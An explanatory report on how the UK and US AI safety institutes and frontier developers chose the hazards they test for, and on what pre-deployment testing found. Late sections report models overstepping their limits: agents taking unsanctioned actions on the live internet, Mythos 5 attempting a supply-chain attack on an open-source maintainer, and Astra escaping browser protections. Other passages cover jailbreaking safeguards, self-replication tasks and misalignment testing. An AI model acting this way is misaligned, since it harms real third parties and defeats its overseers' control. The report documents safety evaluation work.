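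The institute also wrote that the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI had helped it decide which risks were critical. That report came out in May 2024, three months after Hogarth announced the four areas, so it can't have been the source of the list, though it may have confirmed it. The report also wasn't entirely independent of the institute, which provided its secretariat.

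The October post describes one expansion, in which the societal impacts team had begun to consider whether AI could enable crime or destabilise society. This broadened the team's area but also brought it closer to security.

### The American definition

In the United States, the president's staff named the hazards before there was an institute to choose them. On 30 October 2023, Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, defined the "dual-use foundation model" by its ability at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

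- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", where the attacks could hit many different targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

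These are close to the hazards that both institutes later tested and that developers now track. The definition listed them as examples, so other hazards could qualify too. It also covered models that had a dangerous ability but were trained to refuse or had other safeguards.

Biden's order included a principle on equity and civil rights, which named hiring, housing and healthcare as places where AI could deepen discrimination. But he treated discrimination mainly as a matter of civil rights and consumer protection, and left it out of his examples of what makes a powerful model dangerous. When he told NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, his examples were cybersecurity and biosecurity. The one opening for bias was in the guidelines NIST had to write for AI red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order defined red-teaming to include the search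 for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

The order did not last. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The testing tasks of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, a year after the order, the White House gave the US institute more exact instructions. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. He directed it to lead unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and "other risks as appropriate".

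The first task had a deadline. Within 180 days, or by 22 April 2025, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Staff had to find out whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

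The institute could add risks it identified itself. It had to report its findings to the developer and the president's national security adviser, and to suggest any fixes before the model came out.

The National Security Agency was to build classified tests for cyber offence, and the Department of Energy was to build them for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's own tests. The institute would help Energy and Homeland Security plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

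Neither institute meant its own tests to cover nuclear weapons. Most developers' frameworks include them, as did the definition in Biden's 2023 executive order, so on weapons the frameworks are closer to the order than to either institute's tests.

The memorandum is also the best evidence so far that national-security officials set the list. It gave US staff a list from the president, a deadline and a duty to report to his security adviser, whereas UK staff could say they had chosen their areas using a rule of thumb. But by October 2024 the US institute was almost a year old and already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff may well have helped write their own instructions, which would weaken this evidence.

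### The TRAINS taskforce

The US institute acted on the memorandum within a month by setting up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs, on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would develop new evaluation methods together, assess national-security risks and carry out joint red-teaming exercises.

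The founding members came from four departments:

- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency;
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce gave a small institute access to weapons scientists and intelligence analysts it could not have hired, and gave their departments a regular role in deciding how the government would test models. The taskforce's subjects included chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, as well as cyber attacks, conventional military power and the safety of critical infrastructure, and NIST left the list open to others. The announcement did not name autonomy, although the memorandum had. The founding members included no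 civil-rights or consumer-protection agency. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Did the US institute test for societal harms?

The UK institute, AISI, studied AI's effects on society. Its staff ran the career-advice test, and in a review of its first year it listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its evaluations, along with cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards. It published much less about societal impacts than about the other subjects, but it had a research director and a team for them.

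The US institute had permission to do the same. In the memorandum, Biden wrote that voluntary unclassified testing should also address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties "as appropriate". His examples included privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression. The institute was also to publish guidance on societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others.

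This may have led to little bias testing. The required test of two models had a deadline and a list of hazards that did not include bias, and nobody had to report on bias to the president's security adviser. The phrase "as appropriate" left the decision to the institute, which had few staff and several urgent deadlines, and which then built its main partnership with defence, energy and security agencies. Some of its staff may have tested for bias without publishing the results, but neither the memorandum nor the announcement of the taskforce is evidence that they did. With so little time, the institute most likely started with the tests the White House had asked for by a fixed date.

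## Which came first, category by category

When the institutes opened in November 2023, most of the hazards on their list had already appeared in other lists or frameworks. Researchers published a longer list that May, and seven companies agreed on another with the White House in July. In September, Anthropic built a safety framework around weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy, so it cannot have taken those hazards from the institutes. The institutes could still have influenced companies that wrote their frameworks later, and the order of events differs from one hazard to the next.

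### The research list of May 2023

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. They listed nine:

- cyber offence;
- deception;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy, meaning the planning needed to gain and use political influence;
- weapons acquisition, for example by giving workable instructions for a bioweapon;
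- long-horizon planning;
- AI development;
- situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it;
- self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and rents computers to run more AI systems.

Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, and the rest at universities and non-profit groups. Developers and outside researchers therefore produced the list together, so it makes little sense to ask which group had it first.

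"Model evaluation for extreme risks" covers abilities that would help someone exert influence or threaten security, or help a model evade human oversight. It defines extreme risks as those that could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable social or political disruption. It omits bias, noting that existing tests already measured it. The UK institute also cited avoiding duplication when it explained its priorities in October 2024.

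These worries predate the paper. Shevlane and colleagues cite work from 2018 on the misuse of AI in disinformation, cyberattacks and terrorism. They contributed a list that testers could work through, and people still use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines its category of dangerous capabilities with eight of the list's nine items, omitting only long-horizon planning.

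### What seven companies agreed in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their own models, and to have outsiders do so too, with "significant attention" to:

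- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The list did not include manipulation, and the promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The text of the 2023 White House agreements with AI companies is the earliest government document that names most of the hazards, but it is poor evidence that government chose them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) describes safeguards that the administration had brokered, and companies that negotiate a text usually influence what is in it.

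All seven companies accepted the item on bias in the government's list, and they also promised to publish reports covering their models' effects on fairness. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all left bias out of the tracked categories in their first safety frameworks, so they did not simply take over the government's list.

### The dates side by side

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind introduced its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Meta (2025) adopted its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) dates from the same month.

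| Hazard | Research paper | Government document | UK institute | First frameworks that track it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | May 2023, as weapons acquisition | July 2023, White House commitments | November 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 (biological only); Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 |
| Cyber offence | May 2023 | July 2023, White House commitments | November 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 |
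| Autonomy | May 2023, as self-proliferation | July 2023, White House commitments, as self-replication | November 2023, as loss of control | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Microsoft, February 2025 |
| Manipulation | May 2023 | By November 2023, UK summit paper, as disinformation | November 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |

For every hazard, the research paper comes first and the UK institute comes after at least one other document. Shared wording is better evidence of a connection than shared topics, since two groups could easily list weapons and hacking independently. Shevlane and colleagues counted "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage as one sign of an extreme risk. Four months later Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, and in December OpenAI used the same sum. The White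 House commitments contain no such figure. It seems more likely that the three groups had read each other's work or taken advice from the same people than that they chose the figure independently.

A threshold that high also favours bioweapons over biased career advice, whatever any government thinks.

### Weapons and cyber offence

Anthropic's first framework covered the misuse of models to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats or cyber threats. The framework came out about six weeks before Executive Order 14110, so the order cannot have been its source either, although the two give similar examples of dangerous abilities.

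Anthropic began with bioweapons and planned to work out the details with biosecurity experts. Its staff would first describe who might attempt an attack, by what method and against what target. They would then identify the abilities that would make the attack much more likely to succeed and design tests for them. They would measure any added danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic published this plan before the UK institute existed, and the institute later described a similar approach to its own work on cyber offence.

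OpenAI also tracked CBRN threats and set four levels of risk, from low to critical. It rated a model "high" if the model gave meaningful help that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a known threat. OpenAI would not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards.

The first Google DeepMind *Frontier Safety Framework* tracked only biological weapons. The company said that its existing tests already covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it might add them to the framework later. When the framework was published, the UK institute had been listing chemical and biological misuse together for three months. If Google DeepMind had been following the institute, it could easily have shown this by including chemical weapons too.

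The dates show that the institutes did not originate the category of chemical and biological misuse, but they give little indication of whether researchers or security officials did, because the White House list came only two months after the research paper. The researchers' example was a bioweapon. The White House list added radiological risks, and Anthropic then used the full CBRN grouping. Researchers probably introduced weapons as something to test for, and officials' terminology probably widened the category.

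Cyber offence followed the same order, and the dates are even less informative because all five companies tracked it. The details suggest that companies did some thinking of their own. The White House commitments named help with discovering vulnerabilities as a risk, but OpenAI left discovery out of its definition of the lowest level, arguing that the harm comes from turning a vulnerability into a working attack. The order of events suggests that the concern came from developers and researchers rather than the institutes, but it is only slight evidence that it came from them rather than security officials.

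### Autonomy

The origin of autonomy testing is the easiest to trace. Anthropic modelled its commitments on a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals, the testing team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, later became METR. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited the team with originating the approach and thanked it for its expertise, particularly on tests of autonomy. ARC had already helped Anthropic test a model similar to Claude 2 for autonomous abilities.

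Anthropic set a numerical threshold for those tests. It planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model would reach the threshold if it completed half of them at least once in ten attempts each. One sample task was to write a program that could spread a language-model agent across a small network of poorly protected machines. Another was to add a feature to web software, which is harmless in itself but requires the model to navigate a large codebase.

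The later frameworks kept the same scenario. OpenAI's critical level included a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Both are close to what Shevlane and colleagues had called self-proliferation. The companies are unlikely to have each invented such a specific scenario independently.

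The timing suggests that researchers raised self-replication first, and in this case the companies' acknowledgements support that. Google DeepMind also thanked METR for its expertise. Government adopted the idea early, since self-replication was in the July commitments, but evaluators were already working on it, and no security agency had an obvious reason to think of it first.

### Manipulation

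Of the five companies, only OpenAI tracked manipulation in its first framework, where it was called persuasion. A model at the lowest level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "medium" model could match an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and a "high" model could match someone able to change opinion across a whole country. A "critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

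OpenAI wrote that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would have to set off. It included persuasion partly because it defined the category to cover deception and social engineering. For example, a model might need to trick an employee before it could steal its own weights, so persuasion could contribute to a disaster unrelated to elections.

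OpenAI probably settled on persuasion as a risk category before it could have read the UK institute's founding document. That document named persuasion and manipulation in November 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI published its framework. But OpenAI had already listed persuasion, along with cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomous replication, in an update it wrote for the UK summit where the government launched the institute. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI gave the US Senate nearly the same list while the company was still drafting the framework.

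Manipulation fit less easily into Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, which covered damage that a model causes directly and excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". A model that helps to build a weapon easily meets this definition, but one that gradually misleads voters mostly does not, even if the eventual damage is just as large. Anthropic wrote that the broader processes were also important, and left misinformation to other parts of its safety work.

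For manipulation, the order of events suggests that researchers and one developer came first. It gives little support to the idea that the UK institute spread the category, because Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all wrote their first frameworks after November 2023 and none of those frameworks tracked manipulation. However, the institute had dropped persuasion and disinformation from its misuse work by February 2024, so a company following it closely might have left manipulation out too. This comparison covers only the first version of each framework. OpenAI later moved persuasion out of its framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Microsoft added harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

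### The companies that wrote after the institutes

Companies that published frameworks in early 2025 are a better test of the institutes' influence, because both institutes had announced their priorities by then. These companies include Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's framework appears in a comparison METR (2025) published in March. All three had accepted the White House list in 2023, so none was new to the subject.

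Microsoft's framework tracks CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. According to Microsoft, the framework "has its genesis" in the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK institute helped secure those commitments, so it probably helped bring the framework into existence. But the commitments let each company choose its own hazards, and Microsoft credits its choice to unnamed internal and external experts.

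Microsoft seems to have written its framework because of the Seoul commitments and based it on OpenAI's, leaving out persuasion. Both frameworks use the same four levels, from low to critical, and require safeguards to bring a model down to medium or below before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Microsoft's critical level for weapons, which includes helping an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat", the same words OpenAI had used in 2023. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI.

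One detail reflects government policy. Microsoft runs its first round of checks on any model whose initial training uses more than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 had required developers to report to the government. The threshold affects which models Microsoft examines, not which hazards it looks for. Microsoft also cites NIST guidance, but as advice on securing AI systems against theft and attack.

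Meta chose only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It required a hazard to satisfy four criteria:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a path to the catastrophe and simulate part of it.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Existing tools could not already produce the same outcome at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker.
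- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair them.

Manipulation would be hard to fit under the last of these criteria, since false beliefs usually spread slowly and people can sometimes correct them. Autonomy might fail the plausibility criterion. Meta wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes and avoid "theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not plausibly present.

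Meta's choice of weapons is the best hint of the institutes' influence in any of these frameworks. The other companies that covered chemical weapons used the CBRN grouping, but Meta named only chemical and biological risks, as the UK institute had done a year earlier. Meta also says that "engagements with governments" informed its analysis. But even if Meta took its weapons category from the UK institute, it left out another item on the institute's short list, autonomy, which both institutes considered important and which Meta had agreed in July 2023 to examine, at least in the form of self-replication.

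The companies that published frameworks later give the institutes, through the Seoul summit, some credit for the existence of those frameworks. In choosing to cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber offence, they could have followed the institutes, the White House or the three companies that had already published. On autonomy, Microsoft's approach is closer to OpenAI's than to either institute's, and Meta did not follow anyone.

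### Why coming first does not prove causing

Ten Google DeepMind researchers helped to write the May 2023 list, and eight of them are credited in the company's framework a year later. Despite this very direct link, persuasion is on the first list but not the second. A company can take candidate hazards from an earlier list and still choose for itself which ones to keep.

Anthropic may also have acted on what it expected governments to do. It published its policy before either institute existed, but it wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, as well as of ARC Evals' work. Anthropic may have chosen autonomy because of ARC and published in September because a summit was coming, and the policy's date is consistent with both influences.

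Counting citations can overstate a government's influence on which hazards developers evaluate, because a developer may cite a government paper only for its method. Google DeepMind's framework cites a UK government paper on emerging safety processes, alongside work by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a passage about setting thresholds, testing for them, and planning what to do when a model reaches one. Google DeepMind chose its hazards using its own preliminary research into where future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks.

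### From the research list to the institutes

Two people who co-wrote the May 2023 paper later took technical jobs at the institutes, one on each side of the Atlantic. Other recruits came from the same field.

| Person | Before | At an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, as of May 2023 | Chief technology officer of the UK institute since 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021; Alignment Research Center, as of May 2023 | UK taskforce in 2023; US institute by 2024 |
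| Geoffrey Irving | Research on making AI safer through debate | UK institute by 2024 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | Director of the US institute for four days in April 2026 |

Before he joined the US institute, Christiano had endorsed a list of hazards that included self-proliferation and had advised Anthropic on how to test for it. Leung had endorsed most of the UK institute's hazards while working for a developer, before becoming part of the institute's technical leadership. Burns arrived too late to have affected the choices made in 2023 and 2024.

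These moves suggest one way the institutes could have acquired the researchers' list, but they do not show that the recruits imposed it. Sunak and his officials had described the UK institute's broad areas by November 2023, before Leung became chief technology officer. In the United States, Biden's order named the main hazards before the institute Christiano joined was created. Governments may also have hired these people because ministers already cared about the hazards they studied.

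The institutes adopted only part of the recruits' list, which suggests that the recruits did not simply carry it into government. Political strategy, for instance, was on the May 2023 list but not among the UK institute's four areas in February 2024. Most of the hazards that did become priorities also suited a government concerned with national security. Autonomy was the exception, so the recruits' influence is most plausible there.

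## What pre-deployment testing changed

By February 2024, the UK institute had begun testing models before their public release, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's index of its own posts. Testing gave the institutes a more direct way to influence developers than publishing a list of hazards, because a company can ignore a list but will probably read a report on its own unreleased model. The public record of these tests includes repaired safeguards, harder tests and some new disclosures. In the cases below, there is no sign in that record that a company added a tracked category or changed a threshold because of a government test.

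### A government test from start to finish

Testing depends on a voluntary agreement, but the institute has largely decided what to look for before the model arrives. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute explained that its staff design, review and approve their experiments in advance, and also draft the report of results. They call this preregistration, a term from science for fixing a study's methods before seeing the data. Preregistration leaves more time for checking when a release is close. But if the institute hasn't finished a test for a hazard by then, it is unlikely to do so in the few weeks before launch.

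In 2024, the institute said it needed access to the version of the model that the public would get and to a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further for particular tasks. Developers did not necessarily meet all of these needs.

Testers also want regular discussions with the company's own evaluators, who can share internal results and advise on getting the best performance from the model. The company can therefore influence the government during a test.

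The UK institute sorts its work into three tiers:

1. **Light.** Automated tests cover many subjects quickly. They take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
2. **Standard.** Staff work by hand to bring out the model's abilities, devise new attacks on its safeguards and may call in experts. This takes one to two weeks.
3. **Elevated.** Experts probe the model at length. Staff may also run a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using existing tools such as web search. This can take several weeks.

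A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the tests in the next. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, and its staff did not yet know how often a light test would miss a danger that a heavier one would find.

Suppose the invented company Larkspur gives the institute access four weeks before a release. The light tests take two weeks and show a jump in cyber offence capability, and the standard tests take the other two. If the standard results are also worrying, there is no time for the elevated tier unless Larkspur delays its launch. A company's timetable can therefore limit how thoroughly the government tests a model. To avoid this, the institute was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one.

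Secrecy protects both the institute and the developers. The institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits the details to staff on a named list. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. This keeps the tests useful for the next model but makes them harder for developers to adopt, because they can't copy questions they have never seen.

After the UK institute reports its findings, the developer still decides whether to release the model. The institute thought the science of testing was too immature for its tests to certify that a system was safe, so a company that releases a model after a worrying result is not defying an official ruling.

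### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI published detailed results from two joint tests in late 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out on 19 November, after Anthropic released the model on 22 October. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out on 18 December, after OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Both developers saw the findings before releasing their models.

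Both tests covered biology, cyber offence, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks and compared the new model with ones already on the market, mainly the earlier Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The o1 comparison also included the upgraded Sonnet.

| Task | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
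|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK institute: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US institute: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK institute: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK institute: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, the model worked as an agent. Software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran the command it proposed on an isolated computer, returned the result and prompted it for the next command. The model passed if it found a hidden piece of text in at least one of ten attempts. The US institute used challenges from public hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and had experts grade their difficulty on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, where an "apprentice"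 has one to three years of professional experience.

The differences between models were often tiny. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted 14 apprentice tasks, so the gap between 36% and 29% is about one task. Their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) counted 13 and gave the upgraded Sonnet 46%, ten points above its score a month earlier. It also gave two scores for o1 at this level, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. The shorter official account uses 36%. Developers could use scores this unsteady to spot a large jump, but the scores would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model had just crossed a threshold.

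UK staff also gave Sonnet hints or corrected it partway through some cyber tasks that it had failed alone, to find the least help it needed to succeed. This is closer to how a criminal might use a model than leaving it to work by itself.

The US institute gave Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, such as reading DNA sequences, fixing laboratory procedures and interpreting tables. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts at planning how to copy and combine DNA, at laboratory procedures and at reading figures. It matched them on tables. It slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, but only with software tools for the calculations, which the experts also had for those questions. The UK institute withheld its biology results for both models.

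In the AI development tasks, a model had to make another machine-learning system faster or more accurate. A score of 100% meant that the model had matched the best improvement by humans. This work is closely related to the worry that models might automate their own development, although the tasks were small.

Both institutes bypassed the version of Sonnet's safeguards that they tested. The US institute succeeded in most cases using publicly available methods, and the UK institute reported that it could routinely bypass them. Both said this was consistent with earlier research on other models.

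*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. That is a fair reading of the safeguard results, but it goes further than the evidence on biology, because US staff tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons.

The institutes acknowledged other limits. They had little time, and they warned that their results did not indicate whether either model was safe or appropriate for release. The o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. UK staff could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Only two of their cyber tasks required expert skill, and none required state-level skill. No automated task tested whether o1 could trick people into giving up access, although attackers often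 rely on this.

Neither of the institutes' summaries compares a result with the developer's own thresholds or reports that the developer changed anything. The companies' documents add little. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of its work with outside experts. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but describes them as "not included in this report". The clearest effect of the two exercises was disclosure, mostly by the institutes.

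The White House probably based its list of testing tasks for the US institute, at least in part, on the institute's existing programme. Anthropic released Sonnet two days before the institute received the list, and the institute's tests of that model had already covered most of the listed subjects. Security agencies still took part in the work. By December, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were helping with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security were helping with biology.

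### Cyber ranges that became too easy

In 2024 the UK institute's cyber tasks mostly tested one skill at a time. By 2026 it had built cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

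Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part.

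The networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

A newer version of Mythos soon did better. In May 2026, AISI reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had also given this version to its partners. The results of a single pre-release test can therefore become outdated when a developer updates a model without renaming it.

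OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the company network test. Digital Today, a trade publication, reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 in 10 in May. A later run or a different version might explain the difference. Digital Today cautioned that the result came from a controlled research setting and did not directly reflect the public model.

These tests changed the institute's methods. Its staff wrote that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models, so they planned new ranges with active monitoring and people or software responding to the attack. If developers adopted similar tests, a model that passed the old ones might fail the new ones, appear less dangerous, and be treated no more strictly than before.

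Early in 2026 the UK institute and Irregular, a private security company, found that recent models solve more cyber tasks when testers let them use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A company that tests a model with few tokens could therefore place it below a threshold that it would cross with more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one set of cyber results by the number of tokens used, which fits the institute's advice. But OpenAI could easily have adopted this practice on its own, because it sells models by the token and has to know what extra tokens achieve.

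The UK institute's test of Mythos probably did not give Anthropic its first warning about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic announced Mythos as dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The institute had not yet published its results, but it did not say when its staff first had access, so private findings may have contributed. On the public evidence, the test gave outsiders an independent check on Anthropic's claims.

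### Safeguards, misalignment and an accident

The best-documented changes by developers are repairs to safeguards. In September 2025, UK AISI described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. The companies fixed vulnerabilities that AISI staff had found and disclosed some of them in their system cards, but their lists of hazards stayed the same. Unusually, the companies' documents support the institute's account of this work.

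By July 2026 the institute's staff were also testing the internal monitors that leading developers use to watch their own models for dangerous behaviour. Finding a gap in such a monitor can improve a company's safety even if the public never uses the model.

The UK institute also began to test for misalignment. In November 2025 it published results on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This was a new category for government testing, since neither of the joint tests in 2024 had covered it, and Anthropic gave the institute early access to at least one model for it. But Anthropic had worried about models that evade human control since its first framework, and several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025, so the timing gives little reason to think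 the institute persuaded them.

In tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, and in 19 instances AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some of the targets were real people and organisations, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

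Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute made the incident public on 4 August, and names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the other model involved. On 1 October the institute described security changes to its test environment, and three weeks later it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Again, the traceable changes were the government's. The accident is still useful evidence about developers' models, because the model showed a behaviour that nobody had designed a test for.

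### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyber offence, the highest level in its safety framework. The rating was new but applied an existing threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the rating to the company's own investigation, in which the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

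The system card shows that OpenAI's own staff and a private contractor, Irregular, produced much of the published evidence on Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but did not guide its research. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the target lacked some protections, and Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In further tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

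OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards. It encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated them more strictly and began to monitor the public model for unauthorised actions, using a system based on one it already used internally. It attributed the stricter controls on training and testing to the Hugging Face incident, in which its own agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models. It attributed the next round of controls to its realisation that Astra might reach the Critical level.

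On 28 September, UK AISI published a less flattering result. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This finding can be true even though OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A model may behave better across ordinary programming work and still attempt more supply-chain attacks in the UK institute's simulations. The UK test is valuable because an average over coding tasks could easily hide such attempts.

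The new simulation very probably grew out of the July accident, because it tests for the same kind of attack. If so, the institute turned an unexpected event into a repeatable test within about two months. This is the best example here of testing that changed what evaluators look for. The public evidence does not show that OpenAI adopted the test or changed its framework in response. Some unfavourable results from outside testers did become public. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

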